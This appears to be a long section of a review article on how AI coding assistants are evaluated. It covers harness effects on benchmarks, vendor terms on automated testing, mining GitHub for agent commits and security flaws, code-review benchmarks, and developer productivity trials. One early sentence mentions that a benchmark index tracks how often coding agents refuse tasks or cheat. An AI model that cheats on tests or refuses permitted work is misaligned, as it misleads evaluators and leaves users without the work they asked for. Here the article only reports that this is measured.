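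Commercial testers now combine several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an equal-weight average of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of questions about code repositories, and 132 programming tasks from FrontierCode, a private benchmark by Cognition. Cognition does not allow its enterprise customers to publish benchmark results for its products. The index also tracks how often agents refuse tasks or cheat. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page calculates costs from API prices but notes that many users have subscriptions, so a developer's bill could be quite different.

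### The same model in different products

Benchmarks like these can also show how much the software around a model, which testers call a harness or scaffold, affects results. The Terminal-Bench team built a simple harness, Terminus 2, to run models from different vendors in the same way. The table compares it with the vendors' own tools on version 2.1 of the benchmark, using results from Terminal-Bench and from *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a page by the model-testing company Vals AI.

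| Model | Tester | Vendor's own tool | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Vals AI | 57.3% (Codex) | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vals AI | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Terminal-Bench | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% |

Terminal-Bench's own results suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic gain four or five points by designing the tool and the model together, and that Google loses eight. Vals AI's results for GPT-5.5 contradict this. The two testers' scores for the model are nearly the same in Terminus 2 but differ by 26 points in Codex.

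Different settings may be the cause. Vals AI recorded an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per task in Codex and 7 minutes 7 seconds in Terminus 2, which would make sense if Codex ran at a lower effort. Neither leaderboard lists the effort for these runs, so this is a guess. The gap is larger than any difference between products that either tester found for the other models in the table. Buyers who saw only one leaderboard would draw opposite conclusions about Codex depending on which one they saw.

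*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports smaller effects on scores. The researchers ran two models in several harnesses and found that nearly all the differences in score could be due to chance. However, the harness did affect how the agents failed. With both models, OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands more often reached its step limit. Developers would notice these differences even if the scores were equal, because they have to wait for the agent and clean up after it.

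Testers can separate the effects of the harness from those of the model more clearly by supplying the model themselves. The Belgian research institute imec ran two open models on its own hardware and gave them 64 programming tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. This way, no vendor can change or withdraw the model during the test. But few customers use Claude Code with another developer's model, so such a test is better for studying the harness than for rating the product as sold.

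Cursor has appeared in these benchmarks too, through its command-line tool. With the model Grok 4.5, it solved 17.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 34.4% for the best product at the time. Terminal-Bench's cost comparison omits this entry because of a problem with how the tool reported costs. Vals AI's entry for Cursor's tool with Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lists a score of 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but no cost, token count or running time. Official access therefore doesn't always provide enough data to compare products on price.

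### Cursor's answer on official automation

Cursor's terms complicate these tests because Anysphere's policy bans automated access and makes no exception for the company's own interfaces. After Anysphere updated the policy on 11 August 2026, a developer called tanght1994 asked on Cursor's forum whether calling cloud agents through the official API or development kit counted as prohibited automation (*Is this use of Cursor Cloud Agents permitted under Cursor’s terms?*). The developer had an AI product with about a million users and wanted Cursor's agents to do some of the product's coding work in the background.

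The reply from Cursor pointed to earlier discussions and added, "It sounds like your use case is just fine." In another forum thread, *API / SDK*, a staff member described building Cursor into one's own product as "a supported and explicitly intended use" of the SDK. The staff member listed three main limits: customers may not resell Cursor itself, may not train a competing model on its output, and need a separate arrangement for regulated data such as medical records.

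These answers suggest that Anysphere meant to ban only automation it had not approved. A researcher who runs a benchmark through the headless mode can therefore argue, with some evidence, that the company accepts this kind of use.

But the staff were answering questions about commercial software, and nobody in either thread mentions benchmarks or bulk collection of output. Both replies are worded as personal readings ("It sounds like" in one, "in my opinion" in the other) rather than as changes to the contract. The bans on harvesting suggestions and getting around rate limits also remain, so written permission is still safer.

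### What still has no official route

The command-line tools, development kits and cloud agents all run agents. Inline completion, the feature that most early studies examined, is harder to reach.

Copilot's language server comes closest to reproducing use in an editor. A script can act as the editor, sending the server the open file and cursor position and receiving completions. Döderlein and colleagues did much the same in 2022, before GitHub published the server for outside use. GitHub designed the server for people who build editors, and a tester has to decide what a realistic editor would send, including which neighbouring files are open. The results may also differ from those in VS Code, whose plugin has its own code for choosing context.

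Next edit suggestions are also difficult to test with a script because they depend on what the developer has just changed. The script would have to imitate a plausible series of edits, not just load a file and place the cursor.

None of the official Cursor routes described here returns the completions that appear while a developer types. To study them, testers still have to work by hand or write a script that operates the editor. The forum answers about the official interface do not cover such scripts.

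## Studies of code and reviews left in public repositories

Researchers can also study a coding assistant without running it, by collecting work that its users have published. This method, called repository mining, mostly uses GitHub. The researcher sends no requests to the product, so its rate limits, lack of a programming interface and any ban on scripts don't restrict the study. GitHub's rules still apply, including its condition that research be open access, and its search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query.

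Mining public repositories lets researchers study several vendors' assistants at once in real projects, often hundreds of thousands of them. But researchers have to work out which code the assistant wrote, and they see only what developers chose to publish.

### What developers say about their own code

Completions are the hardest assistant output to identify in a repository, because once a developer accepts one and saves the file, it looks like the rest of the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, give this as the reason so few early Copilot studies used repositories. Some analysts compared code from before and after Copilot's release, but this also picks up the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

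Researchers can instead search for developers' mentions of the tool. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched GitHub in January 2025 for "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" in commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) and issues (bug reports and requests). They got 1,179,653 matches. Many came from projects that were building ChatGPT or Copilot into their own software, so the team kept only matches with phrases suggesting that a developer had used the tool, such as "ChatGPT to generate", in repositories with at least ten stars, which left 35,572 matches.

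Of the 32,651 remaining matches for Copilot, 30,356 contained standard text that GitHub's tools insert, for example when Copilot writes the description of a pull request. These matches are reliable evidence that Copilot was used, but most of them show only that it wrote a description. The researchers read 933 of the other 2,295. Only 82 of the 427 issues they read recorded a real use of Copilot, so 81% were false positives, and the team gave up before reaching its target. In 62 of the 82, Copilot had only written the text of the issue.

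The 81% applies to Copilot issues that had already passed the filters. Across all three places, 30% of the Copilot matches and 47% of the ChatGPT matches that the team read were real. A study that counts keyword matches without reading a sample of them could therefore be counting mostly false matches.

Real mentions are also a biased sample. Copilot helped successfully in 96% of the uses that Tufano and colleagues labelled, but a developer who discards a bad suggestion has no reason to write about it. The researchers warn that they see only the uses developers are willing to disclose.

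### Traces left by agents

Agents are easier to find because many of them put their names on their commits. Some commit under their own bot account. Others add their name to the author field or to a line in the commit message that lists them as co-author. Many projects also contain a settings file for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI coding agents and checked samples of the matches by hand.

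| Trace | Sampled matches that were correct | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | Agents that commit under the developer's name |
| Text in the commit message | 75% (2025), 91% (2026) | Commits whose author removed the text |
| Tag in the author's name | 79% (2025), 87% (2026) | Agents that don't add a tag |
| Settings file | 92% (2026) | Projects that keep the file private |

Some of the errors in the third row came from people actually named Claude. Bot accounts were the most accurate trace but identified the fewest commits. In the October 2025 data, they identified 28,154 Claude Code commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 that the researchers found by combining accounts with message text. The larger number is still a minimum, since nobody knows how many commits carry no trace.

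A settings file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not that the agent wrote anything. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found commits with an AI co-author in 3,392 of 4,738 repositories with such files. In the other 28%, the agent may have written code without being credited, or may not have been used.

Signatures depend on settings that users and vendors can change. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and that Cursor lets them turn it off. In VS Code, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so a sudden rise in signed Copilot commits could reflect a new default rather than more use. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that signatures can also disappear when a project combines several commits into one during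 a merge.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without their signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures and trained several detectors. In the test data, 5.9% of commits came from agents. When the best detector flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right 33% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some of the supposedly human commits were probably unsigned work by agents, but nobody can check this.

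The detectors relied mainly on message length and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. A developer who asks the agent for short messages would remove much of this signal.

Horikawa and colleagues also describe a case that no detector could settle. The maintainer of a media player closed a 95-file pull request because it looked AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code, and the commits carried no signature. A dataset built on signatures would count the pull request as human-written.

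### Datasets of agents' pull requests

Researchers can use the AIDev dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), instead of searching GitHub themselves. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. The first release, in July 2025, had about half as many pull requests. For 33,596 pull requests in more popular repositories, it also includes the reviews, comments and changes to each file.

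*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents by bot accounts, labels on pull requests and information in commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared its counts with the commits in their own October 2025 data.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
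| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, so an average over the whole dataset mostly reflects Codex. Claude Code barely appears there, although it made hundreds of thousands of commits. The count of zero for Cursor is probably due to a gap in the search, because Robbes and colleagues found about 40,700 commits with the email address of Cursor's agent when they searched GitHub in October 2025.

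Whether a study looks at commits or pull requests also affects what agents seem to do. Khosravani and Mockus classified Devin's work in both. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. A researcher who looked only at pull requests would conclude that Devin builds features more often than it fixes bugs.

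Unlike rejected completions, rejected pull requests usually stay visible, so researchers can calculate how often projects accept an agent's work. But this rate also depends on when the pull request is opened. Robbes and colleagues cite a website that tracked merge rates and showed that, by 20 October 2025, projects had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex users tend to revise the work privately before they open a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%.

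A large dataset can contain few cases relevant to a specific question. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, started with more than 33,000 pull requests and found 675 that concerned security. Recurring weaknesses in these included injection flaws, path traversal and inefficient search patterns, which an attacker can use to slow a program down.

### Security flaws in published code

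In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how often AI-written code in real projects is insecure. They searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript code with phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", and two researchers read all 3,589 distinct results. They excluded solutions to programming exercises and kept 335 files with comments crediting an assistant and 116 projects described as written entirely by an assistant.

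The researchers collected 733 files, 672 of them from Copilot. They scanned each one with CodeQL and a second tool specific to the file's language, then checked the warnings by hand. They found weaknesses in 200 files (27.3%), with a higher rate for Python (about 30%) than for JavaScript (24%).

The most common weakness, with 114 of 628 cases, was the use of random numbers that an attacker could predict. This is serious in a program that creates passwords but usually harmless in a game, and games made up 16% of the Python files. Most of the projects were also small and little known, so the results apply better to hobby projects than to a bank's software.

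Fu and colleagues then tested Copilot Chat directly on the code they had collected, using files with 295 weaknesses in total. Its built-in repair command fixed 19.3% of them, and a prompt that included the scanners' warnings fixed 55.5%. Mining repositories gave the researchers realistic test material that they would otherwise have had to invent.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, worked on a larger scale. Their searches in February 2024 covered ChatGPT, Copilot, CodeWhisperer and Tabnine and returned 82,413 results. They removed duplicates, documents and languages they could not scan, which left 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They then dropped 586 of these because the search phrase was not in a comment. In 280 of the dropped files, "from" was part of a line of code that imports a library.

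CodeQL found weaknesses in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%). ChatGPT accounted for about 91% of the files, so the result mainly reflects ChatGPT. Two of Tabnine's 24 files in the three languages had weaknesses, but 24 files are far too few to judge the product.

The study's comparison of Copilot with ChatGPT is weak as well. Of the Python files that CodeQL could read, 18.5% of Copilot's and 16.2% of ChatGPT's had weaknesses, a difference well within the margin of error. Schreiber and Tippe suggest that Copilot may be preferable for Python because they calculated 1,739 lines of code per weakness for Copilot and 399 for ChatGPT. But dividing their published total lines by total weaknesses gives 163 for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. They may have averaged over files, but a buyer shouldn't rely on this ranking.

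It is also uncertain how many of the weaknesses came from an assistant. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment crediting the tool as AI-written, but the first weakness typically appeared 43 lines below that comment, by which point the developer may have taken over. Fu and colleagues were stricter with such files and checked the comments around each weakness, but they accepted a project's statement that an assistant had written all its code.

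For Copilot's Python code, the two studies found security weakness rates of 18.5% and about 30%, even though both used CodeQL and similar search phrases. Fu and colleagues counted a file as insecure if either of two scanners found a weakness, which probably explains part of the gap.

### What developers filter out

Neither rate measures how often Copilot suggests insecure code, because developers decide which suggestions reach the repository. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and 40 are insecure, the same share that Pearce and colleagues found in 2021. Developers notice and delete half of the insecure ones and keep everything else. The repository then contains 80 suggestions, 20 of them insecure, so the insecure share falls from 40% to 25%.

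More generally, if a share r of suggestions is insecure, and developers keep a share a of the insecure ones and b of the secure ones, the rate in the repository is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Here r = 0.4, a = 0.5 and b = 1. The rate can also rise. If developers reject three quarters of the secure suggestions because they don't fit the project, b is 0.25 and the repository's rate is 57%. The researcher sees only the final rate and can't calculate r without knowing a and b. Developers also edit the suggestions they keep, and only some credit the assistant, which further changes and narrows the code the researcher can find.

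The filtered rate, which covers only the code developers keep, is more useful to a company that wants to know how many flaws end up in its software. To improve its model, a vendor needs the rate of flaws in the suggestions before developers filter them.

Repositories also rarely contain the prompt. They do when a developer assigns an issue to an agent, because the text of the issue is then the prompt. Codex adds links to a full log of its work, but outsiders can't open them. The assistant's version is usually missing too. Most of the code that Fu and colleagues collected dates from 2022 and 2023, so their result mixes many versions of Copilot.

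Cause and effect are just as hard to establish. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. But 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes, compared with 42% of the human ones, so developers were giving it different work. A small fix may be less likely to need undoing than a new feature, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude Code writes more reliable code.

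### Reviews with visible rejections

Studies of AI review tools avoid part of the selection problem because the tools post their comments on pull requests, where they stay visible even if the developer ignores them. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used these comments in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, a benchmark that covers 18 commercial tools and more than 500,000 pull requests, with new pull requests added daily. One of the tools is Cursor's reviewer. Its users ran it in their own projects, so this part of the benchmark didn't require a script to operate Cursor.

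A language model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems that developers fixed after the review, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had pointed out. These were the five best tools on each measure between 21 March and 20 April 2026:

| Rank | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
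| 1 | Cubic Dev AI (75.5%) | CodeRabbit (49.9%) |
| 2 | Greptile (72.6%) | Qodo (47.2%) |
| 3 | Cursor (68.6%) | Cubic Dev AI (46.6%) |
| 4 | Graphite (68.3%) | Sourcery (46.4%) |
| 5 | ChatGPT Codex (66.1%) | Claude (46.0%) |

Only Cubic is on both lists. A tool that comments more often finds more problems but also makes more suggestions that developers ignore. The benchmark's default score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Cubic scores highest, at 57.6%.

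More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the review. This could mean that the comments were useless or that nobody read them, so the researchers excluded these cases. They also excluded pull requests opened by bots and limited how many could come from one author in one repository. These filters left 41% of the data.

Experts repeated the matching step for 125 suggestions and agreed with the language model on 85.6%. In a second check, they judged 150 comments without knowing how developers had responded, and found that 61% identified real problems. Tools that did well in this check also tended to have high precision in the benchmark (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools).

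Even so, the benchmark measures what developers act on rather than what is correct. A warning about a real security flaw counts against the tool if the developer ignores it, and a flaw that both the tool and the developer miss isn't counted at all. Recall on security flaws could therefore look much better than it is.

The benchmark can detect drift without help from the vendors. Zhang and colleagues looked for sudden changes in each tool's daily score and found eight across six tools. Five matched updates that the vendors had announced, some to within a day. Such changes can make a tool's average score misleading. For example, 66% of Qodo's data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower than the new one, so its average described neither version well.

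Because teams choose their own tools, one tool may review easier code than another. F1 was almost 28 points lower on the largest pull requests than on the smallest, so a tool popular with teams that make small changes would look better than it is. The researchers adjusted for nine such factors, including size and programming language, and the precision rankings stayed similar. They can't adjust for differences they don't observe, such as how carefully a team reads reviews.

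They therefore also ran the tools on the same 50 pull requests, for which experts had listed the problems. The two methods ranked the tools similarly on precision, again with a correlation of 0.69, but their F1 rankings were unrelated (−0.05). Developers fix what matters to them at the time, whereas experts list everything they notice. A buyer can trust the precision ranking more than the F1 ranking.

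Most of the researchers work at Martian, the company that runs the benchmark. One works at Greptile and another at Augment, which both sell tools that the benchmark ranks. Zhang and colleagues disclose this and note that vendors who publish review benchmarks consistently come first in their own. They have released their code, prompts and a sample of the data, so a competitor that doubts Greptile's second place can check how they calculate the scores.

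## Experiments with developers and studies of the vendors' own logs

Repositories contain only the code that developers chose to publish. To see what happens before that point, researchers can recruit developers and study them at work. Each participant types into the coding assistant as an ordinary customer would, so the researchers don't need a programming interface, bans on scripts don't apply, and one person rarely types enough to hit a rate limit. Clauses about publishing results still apply.

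Experiments with developers cost more than scripted tests, though, and produce much less data. The largest scripted study sent Copilot 124,800 prompts, while most of the experiments below had fewer than 60 participants. Developers also differ in skill and speed, which can hide an assistant's effect unless the effect is large or the researchers compare each developer's work with and without the assistant. Vendors can avoid small samples by logging what thousands of customers do.

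### Watching programmers use Copilot

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers, 15 from universities and five from industry. Most worked for 20 to 40 minutes on a task such as writing part of a chat program, and talked through what they were doing. The researchers did not pay participants, but those who lacked Copilot got access to the preview.

The researchers built their theory from the recordings as they went and added new tasks to test it. They stopped at 20 people because the last sessions no longer surprised them. They concluded that programmers use Copilot in two ways. In "acceleration", programmers know what they want to write and use Copilot to type it faster. In "exploration", they don't know how to proceed and use Copilot to look for ideas.

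A benchmark that only checks whether code is correct would miss this difference. Programmers who were accelerating wanted a suggestion that finished the current line. Long suggestions broke their concentration, even ones that might have been correct. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because its suggestions distracted them.

Fourteen of the 20 participants in Barke and colleagues' study used Copilot's panel of ten suggestions for exploratory work, so tests that use the panel are relevant to that kind of programming. But the researchers had just shown everyone how to open the panel, so that share probably overstates how common this use is. The study had no control group either, so it can't show whether Copilot made anyone faster.

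### A controlled experiment on security

Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable in risky situations, but no developer had reviewed those programs. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues tested whether people write less secure code with an assistant. They offered computer science students $50 to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 submitted code, half with an assistant and half without.

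Instead of using Copilot, the researchers built their own VS Code extension, which sent up to 1,800 tokens of code before the cursor to OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model through the API. Parth Thakkar had found the name "cushman-ml" in Copilot's plugin, so the model may have been close to Copilot's. But the extension assembled context in a much simpler way. It didn't read other files, including the one that defined the parts of a list item, and two students copied that definition into their working file so that it would be included in the prompt. This might have been unnecessary with a product that collects snippets from open files.

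Because the researchers built the assistant themselves, they had data they could not have had from Copilot. They knew the model and its temperature (0.6), and they logged every suggestion students accepted or rejected, so they could trace 564 security flaws in the assisted students' code to their origin. Suggestions, including ones the students had edited, accounted for 34% of the lines and 36% of the flaws, so the model introduced flaws at about the same rate as the students.

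The researchers tested whether the data could rule out a rate of severe flaws per line in the assisted group more than 10% above the control group's. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly could not, at the usual threshold of 0.05, for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The paper's conclusion that such assistants "do not introduce new security risks" is therefore too strong for a study of this size.

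The result also depends on the measure. The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line but, by the paper's totals, slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09). These totals don't match the rows above them in the table, though adding up the rows also puts the assisted group slightly higher.

Judging the code limited the study as much as recruiting did. Sandoval and colleagues found that CodeQL missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms, so three of them read all the submissions together, which took 66 person-hours. They published the data, so others can check their judgements or apply a tolerance other than 10%. But nobody can repeat the experiment with the same model through OpenAI's API, because the company has withdrawn Codex.

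### Do assistants make developers faster?

Early experiments suggested that coding assistants make developers faster. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), whose authors include a GitHub researcher, had programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some with Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster. But small, self-contained tasks of a common type are ideal for a language model, and few developers work mainly on such tasks.

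In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied developers doing real work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

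The researchers gave 13 of the developers subscriptions to Cursor Pro, which most used with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They defined the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Across 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages gave +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

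The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much time an assistant saves them.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, not the effect of Cursor in particular. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they used none in 16.4% of those tasks with labelled recordings. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, so beginners or people starting new projects might well have gained time. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would take the result to mean that AI tools were generally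 not useful. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found a slowdown plausible for the selected tasks and the models of the time, but expected people to misinterpret it.

Such precision is expensive. At two hours per task, the developers' pay came to about $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand to see how the developers had spent their time. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many tasks and almost $300,000 in pay.

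### Why the repeat was harder

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
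| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

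Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time for four of them by 60% and save nothing on the rest. The true saving is 24%. If the developer withholds two of those four from the study, METR measures a saving of only 15% on the remaining eight. Recruiting more developers who do the same would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One developer finished none of the tasks the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the task had taken them. These problems come from the products' popularity, and a vendor could not solve them by opening up access.

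METR is considering several redesigns. In shorter experiments with higher pay, more developers might follow the rules. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the work becomes less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also prevent developers from withholding tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

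METR has also tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the real gain was much lower. One reason is that people ask an agent for things they would never have made by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. But these answers are still self-reports, and developers in the first trial reported that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

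METR published the datasets from both trials, so outsiders can check them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* is one outside analysis of the second dataset.

### Copilot against an open agent

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared two products with each other rather than AI with no AI. They recruited 20 students who used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on the same type of task. The tasks were to fix a bug, add a feature, or collect and analyse data from the web.

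Students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands (p = 0.02). The standard errors were 10 and 11 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 to 64 points. OpenHands probably did better on these tasks, but the sample of 20 students is too small to estimate the difference precisely.

Students spent an average of 25.1 minutes on each correct solution with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. This comparison is weaker because it rests on only about five solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The OpenHands figure also excludes the time students spent waiting for the agent. With that time included, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than Copilot, so it saves time only for developers who can do something useful while they wait.

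The study shows how closed access makes more work for researchers. OpenHands ran in a web application that logged every message and action, so the team could calculate times directly from the log. For Copilot, the students had to record their screens, and the researchers worked out from the videos what each one had done. This is workable for 20 people but would be a huge amount of work for 2,000.

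Three of the four authors list All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, as an affiliation. The design did not obviously favour their product, since the students already knew Copilot and the researchers chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone. Many students also said they would rather continue with Copilot. But a replication by people with no stake in either product would be more useful than greater precision in these figures.

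### What a vendor learns from its logs

GitHub can study its users without asking them to record anything. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, all at GitHub, emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the Copilot preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs (*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, 2022).

In those four weeks, the average respondent saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504, of which 241 were still unchanged ten minutes later. The whole group saw about 3.8 million completions, 30 times as many as the largest scripted study requested. The logs also recorded cases where Copilot might have made a suggestion but didn't, which outsiders struggle to distinguish from failed requests.

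The researchers combined the survey answers into a score for how productive each user felt with Copilot, and compared this score with the logs.

| Measure from the logs | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown completions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Completions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Number of completions shown | 0.01 |
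| Share of accepted completions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

The acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive users felt, but a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the differences between users. More surprisingly, users did not feel more productive when their accepted completions survived unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft that the user edits can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line.

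GitHub still uses higher acceptance rates as evidence that its newer models are better. This study gives that practice some support, but only if developers can judge their own productivity. METR's first trial found that they could be badly wrong. The researchers warn against relying on the acceptance rate alone. A vendor could raise it by cutting each suggestion in half, so that users accept two pieces instead of one.

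GitHub published the productivity scores and usage measurements, so anyone can recalculate the correlations. But outsiders can't check how the plugin counted events or read the completions it counted. They also can't check how typical the respondents were, though GitHub reported that the respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than its other users.

### How often Copilot copied code

In 2021, GitHub used logs from an internal trial to find out how often Copilot repeats code from its training data. Nearly 300 employees had used Copilot in their daily work and received 453,780 suggestions in Python. A filter compared each suggestion with the training data and kept the 473 that shared a sequence of at least 60 words and punctuation marks (about six lines of code) with it.

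People then sorted these by hand. After they removed near-duplicates, 185 were left, but 144 of those were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. The remaining 41 were real copies, which is one in about 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot for Python (95% interval: 7 to 13 weeks).

This study would have been very hard for an outsider to do. At ten seconds per request, a script would need 52 days to collect as many suggestions, and those suggestions would not come from real work. More importantly, only GitHub and OpenAI could search the training data. An outsider can search public code instead, but can't be sure whether the model was trained on a particular file.

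The count depends heavily on the filter, which excluded five-line copies and longer ones in which small changes kept breaking up the matching sequence. The low figure therefore shows that long, exact copies were rare, but Copilot may still have borrowed code often.

GitHub published the matching text, the number of times it appeared in the training data and a link to an example, so anyone who disagrees with how GitHub sorted the matches can re-sort them. But for privacy reasons GitHub left out the rest of each suggestion and the code that the employee had written. It also did not publish the hundreds of thousands of suggestions that the filter rejected, so nobody outside GitHub can try a threshold of 30 words.

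All 41 copies came from passages that appeared in at least ten files, and 35 came from passages in more than a hundred. Copilot copied mostly when the user's file contained little code. Tests in nearly empty files will therefore show more copying than developers usually encounter, so they are useful for finding the worst cases but not for estimating the normal rate. Since the trial, GitHub has changed Copilot to require some content in a file before making suggestions, so a later test could give a lower figure even with the same model.

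### Assistants built by researchers

Researchers can collect logs like GitHub's by building an assistant and persuading people to use it. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) describes an early example, a plugin that recorded how programmers used and edited its suggestions. *CodeWatcher* (2025) is a tool for extracting such records from the editor.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, did this on a much larger scale. They released a free extension for VS Code that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The user can accept one by pressing a key, which counts as a vote, or ignore both. In three months, 1,642 people used it. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes. Users got free access to the models instead of payment.

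The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

p = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

If one model's strength is 0.5 higher than another's, it should win 62% of the time. On average, two models were compared with each other about 258 times, enough to estimate how often one beats the other to within roughly six percentage points. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest.

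This ranking was almost uncorrelated with the models' ranks on three standard coding benchmarks (correlations between −0.15 and 0.10), but agreed better with votes on coding questions in a chat window (0.62). These correlations are very uncertain because they cover ten models or fewer, but they give little reason to choose a completion model by its benchmark score.

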